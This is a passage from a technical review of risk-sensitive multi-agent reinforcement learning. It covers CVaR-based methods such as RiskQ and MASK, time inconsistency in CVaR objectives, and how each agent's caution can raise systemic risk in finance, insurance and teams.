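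RiskQ had the highest win rate in three modified versions of a battle with 3 units against 5. In one of them, an agent acted at random half of the time during testing. RiskQ also ranked first on the standard battle of 10 against 12 and second on 27 against 30. Each result comes from at least five training runs. A version of RiskQ that ranked actions by their mean did somewhat worse, so caution itself probably helped here. Shen and colleagues suggest that cautious units stay alive longer, which makes the team more likely to win. If so, caution raised the team's average performance, but that is little evidence about its worst outcomes.

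If defeat is the only loss that counts, the win rate determines the team's CVaR. With a loss of 100 per defeat, a team that loses 2.8% of its battles has a CVaR of 56 over the worst 5% of battles, and any team that loses 5% or more has a CVaR of 100. Most teams in the table lose at least 5% of their battles, so these battles are not a good test of rare failures.

We can't infer the CVaR of the reward from win rates. Even the average reward can rank methods differently than win rates do. In the battle of 8 against 9, QMIX had a higher average reward than DMIX (20.2 against 19.7) but won far less often.

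### Tasks with cliffs and crashes

Shen and colleagues also used two tasks with explicit disasters. In cliff navigation, which Qiu and colleagues introduced, two agents cross a grid to reach a goal. The team loses 1 per step. The reward is −0.5 if one agent reaches the goal alone and 0 if they arrive together. If either agent falls off the cliff, the run ends with a reward of −100. RiskQ reached the best possible return on both maps tested, ahead of RMIX and DRIMA.

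The team's penalty is 100 whether one agent falls or both do, so this task gives agents no reason to prevent their failures from coinciding. The penalty is also so large that an agent maximising its average return would learn to avoid falling.

In the car-following task, two cars drive to a shared goal. They earn rewards for staying within sight of each other and for arriving together, and they may crash if they drive too fast. There were two scenarios:

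- In the "pessimistic" one, speeding always caused a crash. RiskQ used CVaR over the worst 20% of outcomes.
- In the "optimistic" one, the probability of a crash was 0.4 times the excess speed. RiskQ used CVaR over all outcomes, which is the mean.

RiskQ had higher returns and fewer crashes than the other methods in both scenarios. But it used a risk-averse setting only in the scenario where crashes were certain, and a risk-neutral setting where they were random, so neither scenario tests whether risk aversion prevents rare, unpredictable failures. The crash results are also averages, which don't show whether crashes tend to happen together.

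### Mixed risk measures and more flexible models

To test whether RIGM matters, Shen and colleagues gave about half the agents a different risk measure from the rest. These agents judged actions by their best possible outcome, by their mean, or by the worst 20% of outcomes. In most tasks the team did much worse in all three cases, even when these agents were more cautious than the rest. The exception was an easy battle with two units against one, which showed no clear difference.

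In another test on the battle of 3 against 5, each agent used a different risk measure. Performance dropped whether or not the training program accounted for the differences when predicting the team's next action. This is decent evidence that agents trained with RiskQ should share a risk measure, but not that the shared measure captures joint failures. In the two-route game, both robots use the same measure and still can't tell that they should separate.

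The more flexible variants of RiskQ, including the residual one, did poorly in four StarCraft battles. Shen and colleagues conclude that the limits of the weighted sum don't significantly affect performance. That seems right for these battles, especially since DDN also does well with a plain sum. But the conclusion doesn't extend to tasks like the two-route game, where the additive model can't reliably rank the choices, however well it is trained.

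None of these three lines of work reports the CVaR of the team's return among its main results. The closest result is Shen and colleagues' plot of the Wang measure of the team's return, which rose during training on two battle maps. But that measure gives most of its weight to runs outside the worst 5%. Sun and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both evaluated their teams on 32 battles at a time, which would have been too few to estimate CVaR reliably at the 5% level, because the worst 5% of 32 battles is fewer than two.

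### Microgrids

*Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) reports a team CVaR, where the loss is the total unserved demand of three simulated microgrids over a week. The microgrids shared a limit of 900 kW on purchases from the main grid.

| Method | Total cost (yuan) | CVaR of unserved demand, worst 10% (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
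| QMIX | 174,817 | 687.17 |
| MAPPO | 173,537 | 470.51 |
| Factorised risk value | 178,235 | 68.93 |
| Factorised risk value with shared memory | 176,677 | 72.74 |

MAPPO, a standard method, trains each agent's policy using a central critic and average returns. The full method, in the bottom row, adds a shared memory that the agents use to exchange information. Its CVaR was 84.5% lower than MAPPO's, and its cost was 1.8% higher. The agents learned to charge batteries and run turbines earlier in the day, before the evening peak.

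This is a large reduction in a real measure of team risk, but it's hard to know how much of it comes from the factorisation. QMIX and MAPPO are both risk-neutral, so some of the reduction may come from considering risk at all. A useful comparison would be a critic that learns the team's distribution directly. Such a critic doesn't have to be split into parts, because the agents don't need it after training.

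It is also unclear how the risk value affects the agents. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than a baseline, and the factorised risk value serves as that baseline. A baseline that depends only on the situation cancels out on average. The paper's convergence proof relies on this, and its conclusion is that the method reaches a local optimum of the *expected* return. In practice the risk value also replaces part of the future return, so it has some influence on the agents' choices. The two-route game ends after one decision, so there the risk value would have no influence and the robots would again have no reason to separate.

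The evidence is also thin, because the test used 20 held-out scenarios and the table gives one figure per method with no spread over repeated training runs.

### Robots that share a radio channel

*MASK* (Aydın and Ceran, June 2026) combines a RiskQ-style model with limited communication. Aydın and Ceran point out that a robot may act cautiously on its own sensor data and still miss a danger that only a distant teammate can see. In their method, each robot scores how important its current observation is, and a central arbiter lets only the $K$ robots with the highest scores transmit. Every robot combines the messages it receives with its own observation before choosing an action.

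One test had five agents in two groups, which had to pass through a bottleneck and reach a goal at different times. The maximum score was 2.0, which meant both groups always succeeded. With four of the five agents transmitting, MASK reached 2.0, while QMIX and RiskQ, which had no communication, scored between 0.2 and 0.6. When each agent's importance score had a 30% chance of being lost, which stopped that agent from transmitting, MASK still scored about 1.9. In a separate comparison of scores averaged over all of training, allowing more than two agents to transmit added little benefit.

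Most of this gain probably comes from communication, since MASIA, a risk-neutral method in which all agents share their observations, also reached 2.0. The car-following task is more informative about risk. MASK had high and stable returns there with only one of the two cars transmitting, while QMIX and MASIA did poorly. But Aydın and Ceran report only average returns for this task, from at least three training runs and ten test runs at a time, and ten runs are far too few to estimate a 5% tail.

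MASK's stated objective is the CVaR of each agent's own return distribution, not the team's. Its mixing weights can also vary with the quantile, so the proof that RiskQ satisfies RIGM doesn't carry over to CVaR. Communication could still help with joint failures. If robot B announced its route before robot A chose, A's utility could depend on that announcement, and even an additive model could learn to keep the two robots apart. But MASK's robots transmit what they observe, not what they are about to do.

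## What changes when risk builds up over many steps?

In the two-route game, each robot decides once and the run ends. On a real shift a robot makes many decisions, and the team's risk depends on the total loss at the end. Minimising CVaR afresh at every decision doesn't minimise the CVaR of the whole run.

Suppose a robot's corridor is clear on half of its runs, and its loss on those runs is 0. On the other half, the corridor is blocked. The robot can then take a detour, which always results in a loss of 50, or squeeze past the obstacle, which results in a loss of 0 or 90 with equal probability. Let $\alpha$ be 50%.

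| Plan if the corridor is blocked | CVaR before the run | CVaR once the corridor is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 50 | 50 |
| Squeeze past | 45 | 90 |

Squeezing past causes a loss of 90 in a quarter of all runs. Before the run, the worst half of outcomes consists of that quarter and another quarter with no loss, so its average loss is 45. Once the robot detects that the corridor is blocked, runs with a clear corridor no longer count, and the worst half of the remaining runs has an average loss of 90. A robot that recalculates at this point switches to the detour, which raises the CVaR of the whole run from 45 to 50.

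This property of CVaR is called time inconsistency. The mean doesn't have it, because a plan that lowers the average loss after a blocked corridor also lowers the average over all runs. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes two ways to define risk over many steps, either by applying the risk measure again at every step or by applying it once to the total loss.

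### Applying CVaR at every step

A nested risk measure works backwards from the end of the run. It replaces everything that could happen after a given step with a single number, the CVaR at that step, and then takes the CVaR of those numbers one step earlier. By this measure, the detour scores 50 and squeezing past scores 90, both before the run and after the robot finds the corridor blocked. So the robot never changes its plan, but the score of 90 is twice the true CVaR of the whole run.

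The gap between nested CVaR and the CVaR of the total loss can grow with every step. If a robot makes ten deliveries, each with an independent 5% chance of losing 100, its nested CVaR at 5% is 1,000. That is the loss if all ten deliveries fail, which happens about once in ten trillion runs. The CVaR of the total loss at the same level is only about 225. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) says that nested measures often lead to overly conservative behaviour.

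The nested value can also be too low. Suppose the first step leads to one of two equally likely situations. In one, the robot loses 60 for certain. In the other, it has a 25% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. At the 50% level, the nested CVaR is 60, but the CVaR of the whole run is 70.

Distributional methods such as RiskQ fall between nested risk measures and measures of risk over the whole run. They learn the distribution of the remaining return without nesting, then choose each action by the risk of that return, ignoring earlier losses. Muni and colleagues credit Lim and Malik (2022) with showing that, for a single agent, such methods find a policy that is optimal for neither the nested measure nor the whole run.

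### Tracking the loss so far

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives a way to minimise the CVaR of the whole run. For a policy $\pi$ and total loss $L$,

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_c \Big\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

Once we fix the threshold $c$, the inner problem is to minimise the average amount by which the loss exceeds $c$. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do this if the agent also tracks its budget, which is $c$ minus the loss so far. According to Muni and colleagues, Bäuerle and Ott established this approach in 2011. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also adds the accumulated cost to the state.

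In the corridor example, the best threshold is 0. When the corridor is blocked, the average excess is 50 for the detour and 45 for squeezing past, so the robot keeps to its plan. With a budget of 50, the detour would cause no excess and squeezing past would cause 20 on average, so the detour would be better. The best action in the same blocked corridor can therefore depend on how much the robot has already lost.

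Once the robot has used up its budget, every further unit of loss counts equally, so it minimises its average loss and is no longer cautious.

### Adjusting the risk level

The other approach to the whole-run objective tracks a risk level instead of a budget. It starts from the dual form of CVaR, which reweights the runs to make the average loss as high as possible:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_{\xi}\, \mathbb{E}[\xi L], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

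At $\alpha$ = 5%, no run can count more than 20 times its normal weight, and the maximum puts that weight on the worst 5%. For a fixed policy, we can choose the weights one step at a time:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \xi(s')\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(L \mid s').$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, and $\alpha\xi(s')$ is the risk level that applies there. If the robot plans to squeeze past, giving blocked corridors a weight of 2 and clear ones a weight of 0 produces the highest average. The risk level after a blocked corridor is then 50% × 2 = 100%, and CVaR at that level is the mean. The robot compares 45 with 50 and squeezes past, as it should. RMIX also changes its agents' risk levels during a run, but its predictor doesn't follow this rule.

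In 2015 Chow and colleagues turned this recursion into a method for finding the best policy by choosing the best action separately for each situation and risk level. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid than an accumulated loss. Many later papers adopted the method, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail no matter how fine the grid is.

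The counterexample has two equally likely starting situations and an $\alpha$ of 50%. In situation 1, the agent can take a return of 0, or gamble and get −50 with probability 40% and 100 otherwise. In situation 2, it always gets 10. The table shows the reweighted average return for several ways of dividing the weight between the two situations.

| Share of weight on situation 1 | Gamble | Take 0 | Better of the two |
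|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An action's average return over its worst half of runs is the lowest value in its column, which is −14 for the gamble and 0 for taking 0, so the best achievable result is 0. The recursion gives 4, because it finds the better action for each division of the weight and then takes the lowest of those results. No policy achieves 4, because an agent in situation 1 has to pick one action before anyone chooses the weights. The two actions tie at the division that gives 4, so the method could even select the gamble.

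Hau and colleagues confirm that the recursion is correct for evaluating a fixed policy and that methods that track the accumulated reward are unaffected. A similar recursion does find the best policy for VaR, because choosing risk levels and choosing actions are both maximisations and can be done in either order.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to the risk levels. They show that the recursion gives a policy's true CVaR only if the levels satisfy a set of constraints, and that in the known failures no levels satisfy them all. In those cases, the recursion makes the policy look better than it is. They also prove that in some problems no single policy based on risk levels is optimal for every starting level, and they advise training for one chosen level at a time.

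### A distributed method from 2023

The dual recursion would have suited teams well, because agents that all see the same states can each update the risk level without knowing what the others have lost. Al Maruf and colleagues built their distributed method, CVaR QD-learning, on this recursion. Each agent keeps a table with a value for every combination of state, joint action and risk level. At each step, the agent moves an entry towards its own cost plus the reweighted value of the next state, and also towards its neighbours' corresponding entries.

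The method assumes that every agent sees the full state and the joint action, that these completely determine each agent's cost, and that messages can reach every agent through a chain of neighbours. Under these assumptions, Al Maruf and colleagues proved that the agents' tables converge to one another with probability 1. They also proved that the underlying update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the gap between any two estimates by a fixed factor, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting point.

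But that answer may not be the optimal CVaR, because the optimality proof relies on the step that Hau and colleagues refuted the same year. The agents could therefore agree on a wrong value. The sampled version of the update has another problem. It picks a weight for one observed next state at a time, and nothing makes these weights average to 1, which the dual form requires.

The simulation had 40 agents but only two states and two actions. The agents' estimates converged to one another and were higher at more cautious risk levels. However, the step sizes were outside the range the convergence theorem requires, and the paper doesn't report the CVaR of the resulting policy. The method is now mainly of interest as an early attempt to learn a team's CVaR without a central program.

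### Convergence for one agent

RiskQ has a different convergence problem. Shen and colleagues state that the update RiskQ inherits from implicit quantile networks "is not a contraction mapping", so training is not generally guaranteed to settle on one answer. They tried combining RiskQ with Lim and Malik's modified update, but the combination performed poorly. They suggest that fixing the problem may not matter much in practice, since existing methods work well. However, their evidence is mostly returns and win rates, not the CVaR of whole runs.

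According to *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023), the optimal CVaR policy is a fixed point of Lim and Malik's update, but they didn't prove that training converges to it. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) adds that they consider only the special case in which some optimal policy depends on the current state alone.

Muni and colleagues solve much of this for a single agent by improving the budget method. In Bäuerle and Ott's version of that method, the agent's only feedback is a penalty at the end of the run for the total excess over the threshold. The update is a contraction only on a restricted set of functions. A program that starts from ordinary bounded estimates learns nothing, because the estimates all shrink to zero.

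The new version charges the agent for each increase in the excess as it happens. If $b$ is the current budget and $\ell$ the loss at this step, the charge is

$$\max(\ell - b,\,0) - \max(-b,\,0).$$

Suppose the budget is 50 and the agent loses 30, then 40, then 20. Without discounting, the old method gives penalties of 0, 0 and 40, while the new one gives 0, 20 and 20. The total is the same, but the agent learns sooner which step caused the excess loss.

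Muni and colleagues prove that the new update is a contraction on all bounded functions, and that its fixed point gives the optimal CVaR of the whole run. They also prove that a version of Q-learning, which learns a table of action values from experience, converges with the budget rounded to a grid. Training once covers every risk level, because a different level only requires a different starting budget. This avoids the limitation that Godbout and Durand found for policies based on risk levels.

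Rounding the budget causes an error in the CVaR of at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

times the grid spacing. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\alpha$ = 5%, this factor is 1,980. If a single step can cost up to 100, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 takes about 40 million budget values for every state. This is a worst-case bound, and the main test used only 5,000 values. In that test, a simulated robot crossed a grid with craters, and the more risk-averse policies took a longer route and entered fewer craters. All the experiments used tables, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

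### What a team would need to know

The budget method could also help with the two-route game, although Muni and colleagues don't consider teams. In that game, the average loss is the same whether or not the robots share a route, but the average excess over a threshold of 100 is 4 if they share one and 0.16 if they don't. A method that maximises average returns could therefore learn to separate the robots if it trained on the excess. It would still need a mixing rule more flexible than a sum, such as QPLEX's.

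Longer tasks add another difficulty because the budget belongs to the team, and an agent may not be able to tell from its own observations how much the others have lost. Suppose robot A has already lost 0 or 50, with equal probability, when robot B reaches the blocked corridor from the earlier example. The team's loss is the sum of the two robots' losses, and $\alpha$ is again 50%.

| Robot B's policy | Team CVaR at 50% |
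|---|---|
| Always squeeze past | 115 |
| Always take the detour | 100 |
| Detour if A lost 0, squeeze past if A lost 50 | 95 |

B can follow the best policy only if it knows A's loss. Giving B full information during training doesn't solve this, because B still has to act without that information after training.

*Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2015) analyses a related problem for one agent that can't see part of the state. If costs depend on the hidden part, the agent doesn't know its accumulated cost. It has to maintain a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the cost so far, and update it after each observation. Bäuerle and Rieder prove this for objectives based on expected utility, not for CVaR.

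Teams probably face a harder version of the problem. Each robot would have to estimate the team's loss and also consider its teammates' estimates, since those affect what they do next. If the robots could broadcast their losses immediately, they could all track the same budget. But some losses, such as a ward running out of medicine, may not be visible to any robot until much later.

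## When does each agent's caution make the group less safe?

An agent can lower its own risk in ways that make it fail at the same time as other agents. Most of the research on this problem concerns banks and insurers. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) argue that prudent behaviour by each financial institution can make a crisis worse for all of them. They therefore reject as a fallacy a basic tenet of bank regulation, that a financial system is safe if every institution in it is safe.

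### Diversification that makes agents alike

Suppose two agents face two independent losses, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent fails if the loss it bears exceeds 1.645. The agents can take one loss each, or each can bear part of both.

| What each agent bears | Each agent fails | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss | 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
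| Three quarters of one loss, a quarter of the other | 1.9% | 0.43% | 3.3% |
| Half of both losses | 1% | 1% | 1% |

As the agents share more of their losses, each one fails less often, but both fail together more often. With an equal split they bear identical losses, so neither can fail alone. If the losses are 2 and 0, splitting them leaves each agent with 1 and saves the one that would have failed. If they are 3 and 1, splitting them leaves each agent with 2, which makes the second agent fail too.

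As with the hospital's robots, the effect on the group depends on the aggregation function. If the group's loss is the sum of the two losses, its CVaR at 5% is 2.92 with or without the split. The sum of the stand-alone CVaRs falls from 4.13 to 2.92, so an objective built from stand-alone risks would show a large improvement even though the group's risk is unchanged. If the group instead loses 1,000 when both agents fail and nothing otherwise, the split raises its CVaR from 50 to 200.

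Many groups fall in between, where every failure does harm and failures that coincide do extra harm. In this example, the equal split does more harm on average only if a double failure is more than about 12.7 times as bad as a single one. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale and colleagues, 2011) examines this conflict for banks. If the regulator gives greater weight to avoiding multiple failures, the assets each bank would like to hold differ from the distribution across banks that best supports the system. A regulator who counted every failure equally would prefer the equal split in this example, since it cuts the expected number of failures from 0.1 to 0.02.

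The trade-off gets worse when extreme losses are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose each agent fails on 0.1% of runs when it bears one loss. If losses are normally distributed, splitting them equally makes double failures about six times as common. If the probability of a loss above $x$ falls in proportion to $1/x^2$, splitting makes double failures roughly 500 times as common and only halves each agent's own failure rate. The Cauchy distribution has even heavier tails, and the average of two independent Cauchy losses has the same distribution as either loss alone. Splitting then doesn't lower either agent's failure rate, and both agents fail whenever one does.

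For even heavier tails, diversification can increase an agent's own VaR. Ibragimov and Walden, in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, show that similar results hold for bounded losses spread over a large enough interval. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, model financial intermediaries whose individually optimal diversification can be bad for society. The harm depends critically on the distribution of the risks. In their model, the best outcome for society has less risk-sharing and a lower probability of massive collapses. Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Systemic Risk Shift*, also find that diversification by individual institutions leads to systemic risk when returns have heavy tails, and support this with real data.

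### A shared model of risk

Agents can also fail together because they measure risk in the same way. In 1693, French privateers attacked an Anglo-Dutch merchant fleet, causing losses of around £1 million. Much of London's insurance industry had underestimated the danger, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2021) use this case in *A simulation of the insurance industry* to introduce a similar modern problem, that many insurers rely on the same few catastrophe models.

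Their simulation has 20,000 insurable properties in four regions. A catastrophe hits each region about once every 33 years on average, and the damage follows a heavy-tailed distribution capped at the total insured value. Each insurer is cautious by its own measure. It accepts a new contract only if its capital covers twice the 1-in-200-year VaR calculated by its risk model, and it tries to balance its risk across the regions.

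Heinrich and colleagues compared simulated industries in which all firms use one risk model with industries that divide the firms equally among two, three or four models. By design, each model underestimates the risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three, by a factor of two. The models are equally accurate, but each underestimates a different region. The researchers ran each setting 400 times, for 4,000 simulated months per run, with the same catastrophes at the same times in every setting.

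The table shows the number of times that more than 10% of all firms went bankrupt at once. Reinsurance lets insurers pass part of their losses on to specialised firms.

| Risk models in use | Capital of 2 × VaR, with reinsurance | Capital of 2 × VaR, no reinsurance | Capital of 1 × VaR, with reinsurance | Capital of 1 × VaR, no reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
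| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

In the standard setting (the first column of counts), going from one model to four cut the number of large events by 63%, but the total number of bankruptcy events barely changed. When all firms use the same model, they take on too much business in the region where it underestimates risk, and one catastrophe there hurts them all. With four models, only about a quarter of the firms are overexposed in any one region.

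Diversity had other benefits. The industry with four models had about 66 insurers on average, compared with 54 with one model, and left half as many properties uninsured. Its premiums were less than 1% higher.

The experiment changes only the overlap between the models' errors and keeps their accuracy the same, so it isolates the effect of diversity. It probably overstates how much diversity would help in practice, because Heinrich and colleagues chose errors that never coincide, whereas real modelling companies may learn from the same historical data and miss the same dangers. They describe their simulated world as entirely hypothetical because they did not calibrate it to a real insurance market.

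Surveys by the Bermuda Monetary Authority do support the concern about concentration. The share of insurers that used only one vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share that used models from all three main vendors fell from 21% to zero. Heinrich and colleagues think that European rules requiring certified risk models have contributed to this concentration, since they encourage insurers to buy models rather than build them.

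An insurer can improve its own estimates by averaging several models, but if every insurer used the same average, they would all share whatever error remained. The industry might be safer if each insurer used a slightly worse estimate whose errors differed from its competitors'. The same could be true of AI agents that all run on one model.

### Risk limits that make everyone sell at once

Agents can harm each other by reacting to a measure of risk at the same time, even if the measure is accurate. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 90, so its capital is 10. Its VaR is 10% of its assets, and it is required to keep VaR from exceeding capital. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth 98 and the capital is 8, which supports assets of only 80, so the bank has to sell 18. If the price drop also makes the market look more volatile, so that VaR rises to 12.5% of assets, the bank has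 to sell 34.

One bank can usually sell 18 without affecting the price, and is then safer. If all banks have the same limit, they all sell, and there may not be enough buyers at the current price. If these sales push prices down by another 2%, each bank's capital drops to 6.4, and it has to sell another 14.4.

Danielsson and colleagues compare this to London's Millennium Bridge. When a gust of wind made the bridge sway slightly, the pedestrians all adjusted their stance in the same way, which made it sway more. In their model of a financial market, institutions trade with investors who buy more when prices are low. The institutions are indifferent to risk, but the VaR limit makes them behave as if they disliked it, and more so as their capital shrinks.

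The institutions' effect on volatility depends on how much capital they have. Without them, the market in the model has a volatility of 40% a year. When they have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and keep volatility below 40%. As their capital runs down, the limit forces them to sell into falling markets, and volatility rises far above 40%. It returns to 40% when they have no capital left, because they no longer trade. When capital is low, the prices of unrelated assets also move together, because the same institutions are selling all of them.

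The limits can therefore make the market look safer for long periods while making its extreme losses larger. This is a problem for anyone who measures risk from recent data, because measured risk is lowest while institutions are building up the positions they will later have to sell.

Earlier simulations found similar effects. Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001), in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, found that widespread use of VaR limits led to lower prices, with deeper and longer troughs. Zhou (2010), in *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails*, found that a capital requirement in a model financial system made each institution take less risk but strengthened the links between their failures.

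These results are theoretical, and they show that the mechanism is possible more convincingly than they show its size. Danielsson and colleagues calibrated their model only roughly, to daily returns on fairly risky stocks. A published comment on their chapter includes a request to calibrate it to the magnitude of the financial crisis.

### Mutual support and collective failure

Agents can also reduce their individual risk by supporting each other. Garnier, Papanicolaou and Yang (2012), in *Large Deviations for a Mean Field Model of Systemic Risk*, study this with a model in which each of $N$ agents has a state $x_j$ that tends to stay near −1 (normal) or +1 (failed). The state changes according to

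$$dx_j = \underbrace{-h\,(x_j^3 - x_j)\,dt}_{\text{own stability}} + \underbrace{\theta\,(\bar{x} - x_j)\,dt}_{\text{mutual support}} + \underbrace{\sigma\, dw_j}_{\text{random shocks}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average state of the group, and the shocks to different agents are independent. The support term pulls each agent towards the average. While most agents are normal, this protects an agent that has received a bad shock. But if enough agents drift towards failure together, the same term pulls the others towards failure too.

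When $h$ is small, an agent's state varies around the group's average with a variance of about $\sigma^2/2\theta$, which is the risk that an individual agent sees. The probability that the whole group moves from normal to failed within time $T$ is approximately

$$\exp\left[-\frac{2N}{\sigma^2 T}\left(1 - \frac{3\sigma^2}{2\theta}\right)\right].$$

For 100 agents and $T = 10$, this gives:

| Shock variance $\sigma^2$ | Support $\theta$ | Individual risk $\sigma^2/2\theta$ | Chance of collective failure |
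|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 1 in 24 million |
| 2 | 5 | 0.20 | 1 in 55 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 in 1,100 |

In the table, more support makes collective failure less likely for shocks of a given size. Collective failure becomes more likely when the shocks get larger and the agents add just enough support to keep their individual risk constant. Between the first and last rows, individual risk stays at 0.10, but collective failure becomes about 1,100 times more likely. Garnier and colleagues summarise their result by saying that cooperation lowers individual risk and raises systemic risk, and the table shows that this is true only in this sense.

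Mutual support can hide a more dangerous environment from the agents. An agent could instead increase its own stability, $h$, which in simulations also stabilises the group. Garnier and colleagues suggest that agents will prefer mutual support because it usually takes less effort, and an agent that looks only at its own risk can't tell the two apart.

Too little support is also dangerous. If $\sigma^2$ is above roughly $2\theta/3$, the group has no stable normal state, and about half the agents are in the failed state at any given time. Unlike in the insurance simulation, diversity doesn't help here. Groups whose members had different levels of support switched between normal and failed more often than uniform groups with the same average level. The insurers benefited because their errors differed, and other kinds of difference may not help.

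In the insurance simulation, reinsurance, a real form of mutual support, left fewer properties uninsured in almost every setting. But large bankruptcy events were more common with reinsurance in seven of the eight comparisons in the table above, because a failing reinsurer can bring down the insurers that depend on it. The industry without reinsurance also had more insurers, so the comparison is imperfect.

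### When diversification protects the group

The two agents in the example could diversify only by exchanging parts of the same two losses. The result can be very different when agents can choose from many independent risks. *Quantifying the Impact of Leveraging and Diversification on Systemic Risk* (Tasca, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2013) models two banks that each divide their money equally among $n$ of $N$ independent projects. If the banks choose at random, the correlation between their assets is $n/N$, so diversifying makes their assets more alike. A bank defaults if its assets end up worth less than its debts.

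The table applies their formulas to 40 very volatile projects and two banks with debts equal to a quarter of their assets.

| Projects per bank | Correlation between the banks | Each bank defaults | Both default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.5% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| 40 | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Here diversification makes joint default much rarer, even though the banks end up with identical portfolios. Each bank becomes so unlikely to default that joint default is rare even if the remaining defaults coincide.

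Tasca and colleagues report a critical level of diversification, above which additional debt no longer increases the risk of joint default. They put it at five projects for this market when debts rise from 10% to 25% of assets. That seems much too low, since their own formulas give a joint default probability of about 0.01% when debts are 10% of assets and 1.2% when they are 25%. Their broader point, that diversification can offset some of the danger from debt, doesn't depend on this number. They add that diversification works less well in a falling market, and that in some markets no amount of it is enough. If the average project loses so much that a typical bank would default, spreading money more widely makes default more certain.

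Identical portfolios still don't minimize the chance of joint default. If the banks split the 40 projects, with 20 each and no overlap, they would default together about a third as often as when both hold all 40. But each bank's own chance of default would rise from 0.0001% to 0.05%. This is the regulator's dilemma again, but the probabilities are so low that a regulator might not care.

Diversification can also change how failures spread through a network. *How Damage Diversification Can Reduce Systemic Risk* (Burkholz, Garas and Schweitzer, 2015) compares two ways of limiting losses. Under exposure diversification, an agent with $k$ partners loses $1/k$ when one of them fails. This protects agents with many partners, but there is no limit on the total damage a failing agent can do. Under damage diversification, each partner of a failing agent with $k$ partners loses $1/k$, so the total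 damage is always 1.

Suppose a hub has 100 partners, each partner has four partners in total, and every agent fails once it has lost 0.2. Under exposure diversification, each partner loses 0.25 when the hub fails, so all 100 fail too. Under damage diversification, each loses only 0.01 and survives. The hub is less safe under damage diversification, because it loses 0.25 instead of 0.01 when a single partner fails. Burkholz and colleagues conclude that damage diversification can reduce systemic risk significantly by limiting the damage hubs cause when they fail. They suggest that a bank regulator could apply it by limiting how much debt each institution takes on.

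Extra partners are more dangerous when an agent needs all of them to work. In Vié and Morales (2019), *How connected is too connected*, an agent with $n$ partners produces $2n$ goods, but nothing if any of them fails, while an agent without partners produces one good. If each agent fails with probability $p$, the expected output with $n$ partners is $2n(1-p)^n$. With 30 partners and a 1% failure rate, this is about 44, compared with 0.99 for working alone. With a 20% failure rate, it is only 0.07, compared with 0.8 alone. A network that is very productive when failures are rare can therefore collapse when they become more common.

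### What separates the two outcomes?

Some forms of caution, such as holding more capital, protect an agent without making it more like the others or passing its losses on. In the insurance simulation with reinsurance and a single risk model, raising the capital requirement from one to two times VaR cut the number of large bankruptcy events by 81%, compared with 54% from using four models instead of one at the lower requirement. Capital also helps in the market model of Danielsson and colleagues, as long as institutions have enough to avoid having to sell after a shock.

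The benefit of caution can also disappear if agents use their lower measured risk as a reason to take more. When the two agents in the first example split their losses equally, each fails 1% of the time. If each then takes on 41% more of both losses, its failure rate returns to the 5% it accepted before. But the agents now always fail together, so double failures are 20 times as common as when each bore one loss. *A Model of Shadow Banking* describes a similar effect in finance. Intermediaries pool loans to back debt that investors consider riskless. Because the investors neglect the worst cases, they buy more of this debt, and the intermediaries expand while becoming more exposed to risks that affect all loans at once.

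An agent's caution is therefore likely to help the group if it adds reserves, or if it spreads the agent's risk over enough independent sources that joint failures become rare even though the agents' risks overlap. It is likely to hurt if joint failures are far worse than separate ones and the agents mainly exchange the same few risks, especially heavy-tailed ones. Caution can also hurt if the agents make the same errors in measuring risk, if they protect themselves in ways that harm one another when everyone does the same, or if they respond to lower individual risk by taking on more.

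## Does caution about teammates help or hurt?

The banks and insurers were cautious about losses from outside. An agent in a team can also be cautious about its teammates, by avoiding plans that fail if a teammate doesn't do its part. Unlike the environment, a teammate that learns may react to this caution, which can then make the team perform much worse.

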